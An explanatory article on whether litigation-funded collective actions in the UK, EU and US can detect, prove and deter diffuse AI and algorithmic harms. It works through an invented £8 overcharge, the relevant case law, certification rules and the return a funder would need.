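# Can privately funded lawsuits detect and deter small, widespread harms from AI?

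## What are diffuse AI harms, and how would a funded lawsuit address them?

A diffuse AI harm is a loss from an AI or algorithmic system that is small for each person but large in total. For example, a pricing program might overcharge several million customers by a few pounds each. Most of them would never find out, and those who did would have little reason to go to court. The usual legal response to such losses is a collective action, known in the US as a class action, in which one lawsuit is brought on behalf of many people with similar claims. These lawsuits are expensive, and in the UK nearly all the money for the big ones comes from litigation funders, investors that pay the costs of a lawsuit in return for a payment if it succeeds and lose their money if it fails.

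Pricing algorithms have already led to large lawsuits. In the United States, plaintiffs accused landlords of colluding through RealPage, whose software helps set rents. Wilf-Townsend (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* that the software automates decisions for tens of millions of homes. The defendants replied that it only made recommendations, which each landlord could accept or reject.

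Screening tools cause a different kind of harm. Suppose an employer's software wrongly rejects 1,000 good applications for ten jobs. At most ten of those applicants would have been hired, so each lost, on average, at most a one in a hundred chance of a job. Any who would have been hired lost much more, but nobody can say who they are. Wilf-Townsend describes the same difficulty with content moderation, where statistics might show that an algorithm discriminated against Black creators as a group without showing that it harmed any particular one. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of AI in US federal court opinions, makes the related point that harms from algorithmic discrimination are often so spread out and so individual that they are hard to combine into one case.

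Another diffuse harm occurs when a company takes or uses people's data without permission. A UK collective action on behalf of 46 million Facebook users seeks payment for the use of their personal data. Law360's *Meta Tries To Trim Facebook Users' UK Class Action* reports Meta's argument in the Court of Appeal that competition claims do not allow that type of award. The value of one person's data is uncertain and probably small, but even a few pounds each would add up to a large sum across 46 million people.

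All of these harms are hard for victims to see. *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* (Lu, 2024), later published in the Florida Law Review as *Regulating AI Harms* (2026), argued that victims do not know such harms exist, regulators do not foresee them and companies have no incentive to fix them. The article also counts manipulation and addictive design as algorithmic harms, but these fit less easily into a lawsuit for damages, because damages must be set as a sum of money.

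### An £8 overcharge

In an invented example, a subscription service lets an algorithm set its prices, and the algorithm overcharges each customer by £8. In version A the service has 5 million customers, so the total loss is £40 million. In version B it has 40 million customers, so the total loss is £320 million. The two versions are otherwise identical. The example leaves open which law, if any, the overcharge breaks.

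No customer will sue over this on their own. Filling in the court forms could easily take an hour, and an hour of work at the UK minimum wage pays more than £8. The customer would first have to discover the overcharge, which is difficult for someone who sees only their own price. They would then have to prove it by getting the company's pricing records and paying an expert to interpret them.

In law, a negative-value claim is one that costs more to bring than it can recover. Wilf-Townsend points out that a claim can be negative-value because it is small or because it is costly to prove, and that algorithms make proof more expensive. A valid $100,000 claim is worth bringing if the case costs $30,000 but not if it costs $200,000. The £8 claim is both small and costly to prove.

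Combining the claims spreads the cost of suing across all the customers. The law firm BCLP reported in *Swifter and Simpler* (2026) that UK collective actions often have budgets above £20 million. A £20 million budget comes to £4 per customer in version A, half of what each one lost, and 50p per customer in version B. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) applies the same reasoning to data protection, and suggests using collective procedures to hold firms to account for small harms that add up.

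The customers will not put up the £20 million themselves, even at 50p each, because in many collective actions a person gets the same share of the damages whether or not they contributed. *Justice for hire?*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, identifies this as the free-rider problem that funders solve.

### From an idea to a payment

The rules vary by country, and the UK is a useful model because outside funding is so central there. An opt-out action includes everyone in the defined class unless they leave, while an opt-in action includes only those who sign up. The UK allows opt-out actions only for breaches of competition law, and the Competition Appeal Tribunal hears them. They have grown quickly. Legal Futures' *UK class actions have three-quarters of a billion members* (2026) reports, using figures from the law firm CMS, that there were 752 million class memberships by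 the end of 2025, or about eleven for every UK resident, and that opt-out claimants were seeking £85.6 billion. That amount may be far from what they lost or will receive. Big technology companies are now the main target.

Would-be class representatives and their lawyers, rather than customers, usually start a case. They develop the claim with funders' support and without the class, according to Wisking, Williams and Moorcroft-Moran in *Collective Actions* (2023). In the £8 example, a law firm might notice complaints about odd renewal prices, ask an economist to look at them, and sketch a theory of what the company did wrong. If a regulator has already found a breach, the lawyers can bring a follow-on claim, which relies on that finding. Otherwise they need a stand-alone claim, which must prove the breach itself. The government expected mostly follow-on claims when it set up the regime in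 2015, but about 90 per cent of the caseload was stand-alone, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Opt-out collective actions regime review* (2025).

The lawyers then need a class representative, the person or body that runs the action for the class and must act in its interest. Under *The Competition Appeal Tribunal Rules 2015* (2015), the Tribunal may authorise a representative that is not one of the customers if it considers that just and reasonable. The consumer organisation Which? has acted as a representative. Sometimes the lawyers look for a representative after they have worked out the claim, as Oxera notes of cases against Barclays and Apple.

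A litigation funding agreement is the contract that sets what the funder pays, what it receives and how much say it has in the case. The *Review of Litigation Funding* (2025), by the Civil Justice Council, which advises the UK government on civil justice, recommends regulations stating that funders should not control the cases they pay for. A funder's return may be a percentage of the damages or a multiple of the money it committed or spent. On an outlay of £20 million, a multiple of three means total proceeds of £60 million, including the outlay. Percentage returns have caused legal difficulty in the UK since a 2023 Supreme Court judgment, which brought many funding agreements into the category of damages-based agreements. These are contracts whose fee depends on the amount the claimant recovers, and English law enforces them only if they meet statutory conditions.

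The budget also has to cover the risk of losing. In England the loser normally pays a good part of the winner's legal costs, so the representative takes out insurance against having to pay them. When the Tribunal rejected a claim that BT had overcharged landline customers, it ordered the representative's side to pay £14 million towards BT's costs, according to Oxera.

Once the case has a representative, lawyers, a funder and an insurer, the Tribunal decides whether to certify it, which means allowing it to proceed as a collective action. If the Tribunal certifies the case, the opt-out class then exists in law, though Wisking and colleagues observe that its members are not formally parties and may not know about the claim.

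Each side must then give the other its relevant documents and data, a step called disclosure (discovery in the United States). Most of the burden falls on the defendant, since the dispute is about what the defendant did. For the £8 claim, the defendant would mainly need to hand over price histories, the algorithm's design and any internal tests of it, while the customers would have little to disclose beyond their receipts.

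The case then settles or goes to trial. The Tribunal must approve any settlement of an opt-out action as just and reasonable. Either route is slow. The claim that Which? (2025) brought against the chip maker Qualcomm entered the Tribunal in February 2021, won certification in May 2022 and reached the first of two planned trials only in autumn 2025. By August 2025, ten years after the regime began, only one opt-out case had reached judgment, the one BT won. Later that year the Tribunal found for the claimants in a case against Apple, subject to appeal.

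If a lawsuit produces money for the class, members usually have to claim their share. Take-up is the proportion of class members who claim, or the proportion of the money set aside for them that is claimed. Few people may fill in a form for £8. Under the current rules, unclaimed damages go to a charity, the Access to Justice Foundation.

The people involved carry very different risks:

| Party | If the claim fails | If the claim succeeds |
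|---|---|---|
| Class members | Pay nothing, but can no longer sue separately unless they opted out | Can claim a share of the money |
| Class representative | Owes the winner's costs, and relies on the insurer and funder to cover them | Gets no special share of the damages |
| Lawyers | Lose any fees they agreed to defer | Receive their fees in full |
| Funder | Loses its outlay, often after several years | Gets back its outlay plus a return, subject to the Tribunal |
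| Insurer | Pays the company's costs, up to the limit of the policy | Keeps the premium |
| Company | Bears whatever defence costs it cannot recover | Pays the damages, its own costs and much of the other side's |

The customers risk almost nothing, because a right to sue separately over £8 is worth little. The funder carries most of the risk on the claimants' side, which is the main argument for paying it well.

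### Detection, evidence, deterrence and compensation

People who hope funded lawsuits will restrain AI companies usually want the lawsuits to do several things. Detection means finding a loss that neither the victims nor a regulator knew about. Evidence-gathering means getting from the company the documents and data that prove the loss. Deterrence means companies take more care beforehand because they expect to pay. All three are separate from compensation, which means repaying the people who lost money.

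A legal system can detect, compensate or deter harm without doing all three. A follow-on claim may compensate the victims of a price-fixing cartel that a regulator has already uncovered. Even a stand-alone claim, in which the representative has to prove the breach, need not detect anything, because the representative may have first read about the breach in a newspaper. A case may also cost a company a substantial sum but compensate hardly anyone. In the first UK collective settlement to reach the payment stage, over rail fares, passengers received about £216,000 while more than £10 million went to others, according to BCLP. A train company might well be more careful after that, but the passengers would still be out of pocket. Conversely, an economist could expose the £8 overcharge in full, but if no funder took up the case, the company might keep all the money.

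There is reason for particular caution about whether funded lawsuits can detect harms. The Department for Business and Trade lists the original aims of the opt-out regime as redress, deterrence and a fair balance between claimants and defendants, but not finding unknown breaches. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK regulator that enforces competition law and much of consumer law, doubts that private claims can uncover cartels. In its October 2025 response to the *Opt-out collective actions regime review*, the CMA wrote that secret cartels rarely come to light without effective public enforcement, which often depends on a member confessing in return for leniency. The comparison with AI is limited, because an overcharging algorithm is not a cartel and some of its effects are visible in the prices people pay.

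### The case for private enforcement and the basic objection

The case for private enforcement starts with regulators' limited resources. The CMA says it has to choose the cases with the most impact because its resources are finite. In *Private Actions in Competition Law*, the UK government gave the same reason for creating opt-out actions. AI probably makes the shortage worse, because companies in almost every industry use it. Wilf-Townsend expects stretched agencies to concentrate on violations that are obvious, egregious or easy to prove. Funders have an estimated £2 billion in Britain, according to Oxera, and a motive to spend it on cases that regulators pass over. Wilf-Townsend adds that private parties are often closer to the wrongdoing and know more about it than officials do. That is plausible for an employee whose manager breaks the law, but much less so for a subscriber who sees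 only their own price. For diffuse AI harms, any information advantage would have to come from the lawyers, economists and funders who investigate them.

The basic objection is that investors choose cases for profit, which can be a poor guide to social harm. They may fund weak cases if a company would rather settle than pay for years of litigation, and they may turn down strong ones. The consumer group Which? supports the opt-out regime and depends on funders to use it, but says that only claims with very high totals get brought, typically hundreds of millions of pounds or more, and that good claims with low totals are unlikely to find funding. In the £8 example, a funder that spends £20 million and wants a multiple of three needs £60 million. That is less than a fifth of the customers' total loss in version B, but more than the whole £40 million loss in version A. The funder therefore turns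 down version A, although each customer lost £8 in both versions.

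## Which AI harms does the law allow a large group to sue over?

Even if the numbers in version B appeal to a funder, there is no case to fund unless the £8 overcharge broke a law, the law allows compensation for the loss, and a large group can sue together. In the UK, only competition law lets a case cover a whole class without each member signing up. The European Union's system covers far more laws, but only approved bodies can bring the cases. In the United States, a class can sue under almost any law that lets an individual sue, though many claims fail before a court looks at what the company did.

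### The UK's competition-only rule

The £8 customers could bring an opt-out action in the UK only if the company broke competition law. It did if it colluded with its rivals. If it dominates its market, charging an unfairly high price may also be a breach, as an abuse of dominance. If neither is true, the company may still have broken consumer law, for instance by misleading people about renewal prices, but no opt-out action exists for that.

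The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *AI x Dispute Resolution* (2026) lists two other routes. Under a group litigation order, a court manages many individual claims together, but each customer still has to bring one, and few would bother for £8. In a representative action, one person sues on behalf of everyone with the "same interest" in the claim. Although the rest of the group need not do anything in theory, the firm regards this route as effectively opt-in, and a 2021 ruling about data largely explains why.

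In the UK Supreme Court's *Lloyd (Respondent) v Google LLC (Appellant)* (2021), Richard Lloyd, backed by a commercial litigation funder, sought compensation for a class of iPhone users whose personal data, he alleged, Google had processed unlawfully. To claim for all of them together, he needed a loss that they shared, so he argued that each had lost control of their data. As Monckton Chambers' *Representative actions & data protection* (2021) explains, the court held that the Data Protection Act 1998 gives no damages for loss of control without proof of financial damage or distress. These vary from person to person, so a court would have to assess each user's compensation separately.

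The ruling still allows a representative to ask a court to declare that a company broke data protection law, and the affected people can then seek damages in a group action or one by one, according to the legal blog Panopticon's *Representation of the people* (2021). This is of little use to a funder, because a declaration produces no money to share and the second stage brings back all the costs of individual claims. The ruling concerned the 1998 Act, which Parliament had already replaced in 2018, so it does not formally settle what the newer law allows, but a funder would be taking a large risk to find out.

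### Data and algorithm complaints as competition claims

Lawyers have responded by pleading complaints about data and algorithms as abuses of dominance. The largest example is the Facebook case, in which Dr Liza Lovdahl Gormsen represents people who used the service in the UK between February 2016 and October 2023. The Court of Appeal's *Meta Platforms Inc & Ors v Gormsen* (2026) summarises her argument. To join Facebook, people had to let it collect data about what they did elsewhere, including on Instagram and on other companies' websites and apps. A data protection claim would depend on whether they had validly agreed to this. Gormsen instead argues that the data was the price users paid for a "free" service, and that Facebook, as a dominant company, set that price too high.

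Gormsen's economic expert proposes to value the data with a Nash bargaining model, a standard method for working out how two parties would split the gains from a deal. The model starts with what each side would have without a deal, then divides the extra value the deal creates according to each side's bargaining power. Gormsen argues that a fair bargain would have passed some of the data's value to users. The expert also plans to look at the years before Facebook collected outside data, when it was already very profitable.

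Gormsen also wants "user damages", which are payment for the wrongful use of something valuable even when its owner is no poorer. The Court of Appeal quotes an old example of a man who takes a horse from a stable without permission, rides it and returns it unharmed. The owner has lost nothing in the usual sense but can still demand the price of hiring the horse. Such an award would avoid much of the difficulty that defeated Lloyd. Solicitors Journal's *Meta Platforms v Lovdahl Gormsen* reports that in July 2026 the court dismissed Meta's objection to such a claim. Gormsen may now argue for user damages at trial, where she still has to prove the abuse.

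The case has been slow even for a collective action. The Competition Appeal Tribunal first considered certification in early 2023, paused the case for six months and held a second hearing in January 2024 before allowing it to proceed. The parties spent much of 2025 arguing over disclosure. The ten-week trial should begin in October 2028, more than twelve years after the start of the period the claim covers.

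The claimants suing Amazon over its Buy Box take the same approach to a ranking algorithm. The Buy Box is the part of a product page that holds the purchase buttons, and an algorithm picks which seller's offer appears there. The claimants allege that Amazon favoured its own offers and those of sellers who pay for its delivery service, and that shoppers missed better deals as a result. Because they plead this as an abuse of dominance, they do not have to show that Amazon deceived any particular shopper.

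The practice extends well beyond technology. The law firm RPC describes claims that water companies abused their dominance by under-reporting pollution to their regulator and then overcharging customers. BCLP reports that the government has complained of claims "dressed up" as abuse of dominance and thinks they make proceedings needlessly complex. The government has a point, because Gormsen's team must define a market, prove that Facebook dominated it and model a bargain that never took place, all to bring what most people would call a privacy complaint.

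Many AI harms cannot be recast in this way. When a biased hiring tool comes from one of a dozen competing suppliers, no dominant company is involved, and a rejected application is hard to describe as an unfair price. The same is true when a mid-sized bank's chatbot gives bad advice.

### Certification is getting harder

A claim that fits competition law still needs certification under the tests in the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Waterside Class Limited v Mowi ASA* (2026). It must be just and reasonable for the representative to act. The claims must belong to an identifiable class, raise common issues and be suitable for collective proceedings. The representative also needs a credible method for showing loss across the class and some evidence that the data for it exists. This last requirement is hard to meet in an algorithm case because the company holds most of the data and usually hands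 it over only after certification.

For several years the threshold for certification was fairly low. The Supreme Court held in *Mastercard v Merricks* (2020) that certification does not test the merits, meaning the strength of the claim. It moved the law the other way in December 2025, when it ruled against the would-be representative in *Evans v Barclays*, a case about the rigging of currency markets, as RPC reports. According to BCLP, the court emphasised the merits as a factor in the Tribunal's decision on whether a claim should be opt-out or only opt-in, and some defendants now want the Tribunal to remove opt-out status from cases it has already certified.

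Law360's *Major Banks Face Fresh Bid For Opt-In FX Rigging Claim* describes an attempt to revive the currency case on an opt-in basis. This could work for businesses that traded large amounts of currency and have a lot to recover, but it would be almost no use to people who are each owed £8.

*Waterside* faced a different obstacle, a budget larger than the sum shoppers were likely to receive. A company formed for the case wanted to sue salmon producers over alleged price-fixing, on behalf of an estimated 35 to 44 million UK shoppers. Its budget was about £21 million, including an initial payment for insurance but not success fees or the funder's return. The Competition Appeal Tribunal estimated that shoppers would receive between £0.7 million and £3.1 million if take-up matched that of the earlier rail-fares settlement, where class members claimed about 0.9 per cent of the money. Even with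 five times that take-up, they would receive at most £15.6 million.

The Tribunal refused certification in April 2026 and called the costs "inexplicably high". Asda and Tesco were already suing over essentially the same facts, and the representative had not planned to share their evidence or experts. The Tribunal also criticised the representative's sole director, who was charging £300 an hour, for failing to weigh the costs against what the class would get. Macfarlanes' *Not at all costs* identifies this as the first time the Tribunal had found claims ineligible solely on cost-benefit grounds.

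The Tribunal accepted that a collective action was in principle the right way to bring the complaint about salmon prices, and it did not reject the complaint itself. It invited a new application with a smaller budget and a better way of paying people. It suggested that a scheme run with retailers' help might return close to 100 per cent of the damages, after costs and the funder's fee.

Wolters Kluwer's *Waterside* questions whether smaller collective actions can survive this approach. In the £8 example, if customers claimed 0.9 per cent of their losses, they would receive £360,000 in version A and £2.9 million in version B, against a budget of £20 million, so both versions would fail. But a subscription service has records of its customers and what they paid, and could credit their accounts automatically. The test may therefore be easier to pass for an online overcharge than for salmon,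 which most people bought years ago without keeping the receipt. The test would be much harder to pass for people who never had an account with the defendant, such as those whose photographs a company collected from the web.

The government wants to raise the threshold further. In July 2026 it opened a consultation, arguing that certification was too easy to be an effective filter. Under the proposals, as BCLP sets them out, the Tribunal would consider the merits, give more weight to costs and benefits, and check that there is enough evidence to assess damages for the class as a whole. It would also judge in "absolute terms" whether a claim is suitable for collective proceedings. At present it can compare a collective action with individual claims, which favours an £8 claim because nobody would bring it individually. The proposal would remove this advantage.

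These changes would spare companies the cost of defending some hopeless cases. They would also block some good claims about algorithms, because a representative would have to show that the case was strong while the company still held the best evidence. The consultation, which closed on 25 September 2026, proposed keeping the opt-out regime limited to competition law for now.

### A possible regime for consumer claims

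Any wider right to sue would probably come from a separate project at the Law Commission, the body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales. Under its *Consumer Class Actions Project Terms of Reference* (2026), the Commission will weigh the benefits and risks of class actions for breaches of consumer law and recommend how such a regime should work. It will consider which claims should count as consumer claims, whether to allow opt-in as well as opt-out actions, and how to fund them. The project could give the £8 customers a way to enforce an existing right, but it could not create a new right to fair treatment by an algorithm, because it will not consider whether consumers' existing rights are adequate. Job applicants might gain nothing, because they are not obviously consumers.

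The first funded opt-out case under consumer law is several years away at best. According to the Law Commission's *Consumer class actions* (2026), the Commission was due to start work in autumn 2026, and an initial questionnaire closed on 30 October. A consultation paper will follow, but the Commission has not set a date. The law firm Clyde & Co thinks a formal consultation might take place before the end of 2027, with recommendations some time later. Parliament would then have to pass a law to allow such cases.

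### The European Union's approved claimants

The EU has already gone further with its Representative Actions Directive, which requires every member state to let "qualified entities" (consumer organisations or public bodies) sue on behalf of consumers. Simmons & Simmons say these entities can seek an injunction to stop the conduct or redress such as compensation and refunds. The directive covers many EU laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and product safety rules. A consumer group could therefore challenge Facebook's data collection as a breach of data protection law without proving that Facebook was dominant, but it would still have to show a loss that the GDPR compensates.

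Some countries apply the directive by allowing opt-out actions and others require consumers to sign up, which gives claimants a reason to seek a favourable court. A funder also usually has to work with an approved organisation instead of setting up a company for one case, as the salmon claimants did.

From 2 August 2026, qualified entities can also sue over breaches of the EU's AI Act, which Article 110 of the Act adds to the directive's list of laws. But the Act's duties begin at different times. Its ban on certain harmful forms of manipulation has applied since February 2025. The rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring software, were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for hiring software to as late as December 2027. A claim about a biased screening tool cannot rely on those rules until they apply.

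The AI Act regulates companies but gives individuals no right to damages, so claimants who want money have to combine it with a law that does. Simmons & Simmons expect more of these "hybrid" actions, which combine the AI Act with the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and consumer law, and cite cases against TikTok and X as the model. They also expect follow-on actions once regulators start to find breaches of the Act. A new Product Liability Directive, which Mondaq describes as intended to lower the burden of proof for individual claimants, may help in some cases. The AI Act is a promising addition to collective claims but is still unproven.

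### The United States: standing, arbitration and fixed damages

American class actions can be brought under many areas of law, and groups have sued over AI under consumer, privacy, antitrust, discrimination and copyright law. Most of the difficulties these suits face don't come from limits on which areas of law they can use.

One is standing, the rule that a person can sue in federal court only over a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit reporting company's software had compared people's names with a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals, and wrongly flagged 8,185 class members as possible matches. The US Supreme Court allowed damages for the false alerts only for the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but nobody outside the company had seen it. On this reasoning, a person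 whom an algorithm scores wrongly may have no claim until somebody uses the score. The £8 customers would meet the standing rule, because even a small loss of money is a concrete injury.

These claims would probably fail because of arbitration clauses instead. Many American consumer contracts require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one at a time. *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) began when a couple had to pay $30.22 in sales tax on phones advertised as free. The Supreme Court enforced the arbitration clause in their contract and its ban on class actions, even though very few people would go through arbitration over $30. A subscription service can put the same clause in its terms. The clause normally binds only people who accepted the terms, so it gives a company less protection against claims from others, such as people whose face images it collected from public photographs.

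*Visible to the Court* found that companies often use standing, arbitration and similar defences to end AI cases before a court considers the harm. Platforms also have statutory immunity, under Section 230, for content that other people post. In *Force v. Facebook*, an appeals court applied this immunity to claims about Facebook's recommendation algorithm, so it did not have to decide whether the algorithm contributed to the harm.

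Some American statutes set a fixed sum for each violation, which makes tiny injuries much more attractive to sue over because victims do not have to prove how much they lost. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act allows $500 for an unlawful automated call. Each call may take only ten seconds of someone's time, but a million of them could cost the caller $500 million. Claimants have used this law against robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice with AI. Illinois has a similar law for face scans and fingerprints. Fixed damages would have solved Lloyd's problem in the UK, since every iPhone user could have claimed the same amount without proving distress.

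The best-known AI settlement involved much larger individual claims. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers who accused it of downloading pirated books, or roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books. That was enough to make people come forward, and a list of titles showed which works were covered. The settlement is therefore weak evidence that class actions can deal with losses of a few pounds each, spread over people who do not know they lost anything.

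### Which AI harms reach American courts?

*Visible to the Court* gives a rough picture of which AI harms reach American courts. Its researchers searched a government archive for federal court opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence or machine learning in the first ten pages. They read the 727 they found and kept the 559 in which AI was central. They developed categories by hand, had an AI model, GPT-5, label most of the opinions, and checked a random sample of 50 themselves.

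Only 37 of the opinions involved class actions. Of these, 25 relied on consumer protection statutes, 16 on privacy law and 9 on tort law, with some relying on more than one. Far more opinions (217) were about the use of AI in litigation itself, for example by lawyers who filed documents written by a chatbot.

The researchers compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups made up 14.88 per cent of the incidents but, in the paper's table, only 4.69 per cent of the opinions. The table's figure is a little odd because it divides 22 discrimination opinions by 469, while the paper's text divides the same 22 by 559 and gets 3.94 per cent. A fairer comparison might exclude from the 559 the 217 opinions about AI in litigation, since they are mostly not about harm to the public. The share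 would then be 6.4 per cent, still less than half the share among incidents.

This gap is suggestive, but it does not measure how many victims of discrimination go without a remedy. The search would have missed opinions that used only terms such as "algorithm" or "automated decision system", which may well appear in discrimination cases. The archive covers only federal courts and leaves out disputes that settled or went to arbitration without a written opinion. The incident database is not a representative sample of harm either, because it depends on somebody noticing and reporting an incident, which is least likely for the small, hidden losses that funded lawsuits are supposed to find.

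### One algorithm, many different outcomes

AI can make it easier or harder for people to sue as a group. It helps when one system replaces many separate decisions. A court may see a hundred separate disputes when a hundred managers each reject applicants in their own way, but if their employers all buy the same screening software, the applicants can all argue about the same program. *Visible to the Court* describes one such case, *Mobley v. Workday*, in which the plaintiff alleged that Workday had integrated a hiring system biased against people over 40 into several employers' recruitment. Simmons & Simmons think AI claims are attractive to funders because a single flaw can affect a huge number of people.

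But AI also allows a company to treat every customer differently. A web page gives everybody the same information about a fee, but a chatbot might mislead one customer, warn another and never mention the fee to a third. A court could not tell who was deceived without reading the conversations. Prices raise the same problem. The £8 example assumes that everyone overpaid by the same amount, but a pricing algorithm might charge some people £20 too much and give others a discount. Those with discounts lost nothing and may be happy with the algorithm. An American court will usually certify a class for damages only if the questions its members share outweigh those that differ from one member to another, so a company that personalises its prices may be harder to sue than one that overcharges everyone equally.

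Legislators can write rules that reduce this problem. They can make the developer of a faulty system liable, as well as the many businesses that use it, so that the dispute centres on the developer's conduct. Or they can ban the use of a certain kind of system, in which case claimants need not prove what it did to each person. But companies may then have to pay people whom the system never harmed.

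In UK competition cases, the Competition Appeal Tribunal can award a single sum for the loss of the whole class, and the Supreme Court said in *Merricks* that a central purpose of this power is to avoid assessing each person's loss. The class representative would still need a credible estimate of the total and a sensible way to divide it. Even so, customers of a dominant company that personalises its prices might find it easier to sue together in the UK than in the United States. Applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool are better placed in the United States, where they can at least try to sue as a group, because the UK offers them no opt-out action.

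## How do funders choose cases, and would a small AI harm qualify?

Even where the law lets a large group sue, someone has to pay for the case, and funders reject nearly all applicants. *How Firms Can Improve Their Chances For Litigation Funding* (Penton, 2022) reports that Omni Bridgeway, one of the world's largest funders, accepted 77 of the 1,727 applications it received in the year to June 2021, or 4.5 per cent. The Civil Justice Council's review gives an acceptance rate of 3 to 5 per cent for funders generally.

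Some respondents to that review thought the figure showed that funders do little for access to justice, while others thought it showed that funders keep weak claims out of court. The Council rejected the first view, because a single opt-out action can represent millions of people. The acceptance rate is poor evidence for the second view, because funders also reject cases for being too small, too slow or too early. Sarah Tsou of Omni Bridgeway told Penton that rejected applicants can reapply later in the same case and be accepted, and that law firms her company knows well have a much lower rejection rate.

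### What funders look for

Omni Bridgeway's *Litigation Finance* describes a three-step process. The funder first signs a confidentiality agreement and initially reviews the dispute. If it is interested, it proposes financial terms and then investigates in detail the strength of the claim, the likely damages, the prospects of settling and collecting the money, the capital needed and the lawyers' track record. Finally, a committee of senior lawyers decides whether to invest.

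Funders look first at the chance of winning, which is easier to judge once a case is under way. The US head of Therium, another funder, told Penton that it generally would not back lawyers who were still "kicking around an idea". He preferred cases that had survived an early attempt to have them dismissed but were not yet close to trial. A case about a hidden AI harm starts as little more than an idea, so somebody has to pay for the first investigation before most funders will take an interest. In some countries, Omni Bridgeway partly fills this gap with "seed financing", which pays for expert opinions on whether a claim is viable.

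Funders then compare the likely recovery with the budget. Omni Bridgeway's *Funding for Companies* asks for an expected judgment of more than ten times the funding. Much of the expected money may never arrive. Tsou said that applicants often assume the best possible damages and underestimate the time and cost of getting them. Suppose a funder wants three times its outlay from a case expected to recover ten times that outlay. It takes 30 per cent of the money if all goes well, but 60 per cent if the case settles for half the expected amount. A higher ratio of expected recovery to funding makes it more likely that something will be left for the claimants.

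Under the ten-times rule, a case with a £20 million budget needs an expected judgment above £200 million. Version B of the £8 overcharge, with a total loss of £320 million, passes. Version A fails because its total loss of £40 million is only twice the budget. Omni Bridgeway wrote the rule for companies with commercial disputes, and a funder of consumer claims might accept a lower ratio, but version A is far below the threshold.

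Funders have less control over how long a case lasts. Omni Bridgeway's annual report, *Appendix 4E* (2026), warns shareholders that a funder cannot determine this, and that a long case can also exceed its budget. Omni Bridgeway's contracts partly compensate it, since its share of the proceeds generally rises the longer a case runs, which leaves less for the claimants.

The defendant must also be able to pay. Omni Bridgeway checks this before it invests and keeps checking, because a company's finances can deteriorate during a long case. This steers funders towards claims against very large technology companies. A start-up whose chatbot misled a million people might have almost no money to pay damages, so a funder would probably reject the case even if the start-up were plainly at fault.

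Even a rich company may refuse to pay after losing, or keep its assets in a country whose courts are slow to enforce foreign judgments. In the UK, funders also have to consider whether a court will enforce their contract with the claimant.

Omni Bridgeway lists among its risks that a few large losses could damage its overall returns, especially where investments "share common characteristics". This risk could matter a great deal for AI cases. Funders tolerate losing individual cases because they expect others to win, but ten claims about pricing algorithms might all rest on the same untested legal theory, and one appeal ruling could defeat them all. *Lloyd v Google* had a similar effect on mass data protection claims. A sensible funder might therefore back one or two such cases and wait for a result before backing more.

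Funders remain uncertain about what cases are worth even after careful screening. Omni Bridgeway's *FY26 results* (2026) report that developments in 217 cases reduced the estimated value of the company's portfolio by a net A$333 million in the year to June 2026. The portfolio was worth A$3.8 billion at the end of that year. Cases that finished or partly finished brought in slightly more than the company had valued them at, so its estimates are of some use. But Omni Bridgeway has decades of records on commercial disputes, and no one has a comparable record for claims about algorithms.

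### The £8 overcharge as an investment

Suppose a funder is considering the £8 claim. The case will cost £20 million and has a 50 per cent chance of success. The funder receives £60 million after six years if it succeeds, and nothing if it fails. Six years is not pessimistic, since Gormsen's claim against Meta will take nearly that long just to get from its first certification hearing to trial.

On average, the funder gets back £30 million, half of the £60 million. A profit of £10 million on an outlay of £20 million over six years amounts to about 7 per cent a year (1.07⁶ ≈ 1.5). An investor might hope for something similar from ordinary shares, which are much easier to sell. Omni Bridgeway reports a return of 40 per cent a year on the investments it fully or partly completed over the past five years. That figure excludes cases that are still running, which may include some of the worst,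 but a funder with such a record is unlikely to find 7 per cent attractive.

The calculation slightly understates the return, because it assumes that the funder pays all £20 million on the first day. If the funder paid in six equal instalments, one at the start of each year, the average return would be nearly 12 per cent, which is still modest for an investment with an even chance of total loss.

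Each line below changes one assumption in the simpler version, where the funder pays everything at the start, to show how sensitive the answer is to that assumption.

| Change | Average return per year |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Chance of success is 40%, not 50% | 3% |
| Proceeds on success are £48 million, not £60 million | 3% |
| Budget is £25 million, not £20 million, with the same proceeds | 3% |
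| Payment takes eight years, not six | 5% |
| Payment takes four years, not six | 11% |
| Chance of success is 60%, not 50% | 10% |
| Chance of success is one in three | 0% |

The average return depends on the chance of success multiplied by the proceeds and divided by the budget, so all three have the same proportional effect. Delay matters less because it lowers the annual return but cannot by itself turn an average profit into a loss.

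The chance of success is probably the hardest of these to estimate. If a funder gives a new legal theory about an algorithm a 50 per cent chance and the true figure is 30, it loses money on average. But the size of the proceeds has more effect on which harms lead to funded cases, because it varies much more. Among cases that a funder would take seriously, the chance of success might run from 30 to 80 per cent, less than a threefold range, while the victims' total loss can easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

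Version A fails whatever the chance of success, because the funder's £60 million exceeds the customers' total loss of £40 million. Even if the company also had to repay two-thirds of the claimants' legal costs, or about £13 million, the total of £53 million would be less than the funder's £60 million, and the customers would get nothing.

Version B could qualify for funding, but this is far from certain. To average a 20 per cent annual return, the funder would need about £119 million from a successful case if it paid everything up front, or about £79 million if it paid in instalments. Both are well below the £320 million that customers lost, but that is the most the case could recover, and companies rarely settle for the full amount. If this one settled for £100 million, a funder taking £79 million would leave about 50p for each of the 40 million customers, before anyone else took a share.

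### Total loss, cost of proof and loss per person

The loss per person barely affects a funder's decision. If a different algorithm overcharged 400,000 customers by £800 each, the total would again be £320 million, and a funder would find the case about as attractive as version B if it cost the same to prove. If the algorithm overcharged only 5,000 people by £800 each, the total would be £4 million and no funder would spend £20 million on the case, although each victim lost a hundred times as much as the customers who were overcharged £8.

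The cost of proving a case matters as much as the total loss. Suppose that in version A an employee had leaked an email admitting the overcharge, and the company's billing records showed who had paid it. If the case cost £3 million, a funder that wanted three times its money would need £9 million, less than a quarter of the £40 million loss. A small harm can therefore qualify if it is cheap to prove, but algorithms tend to make proof more expensive.

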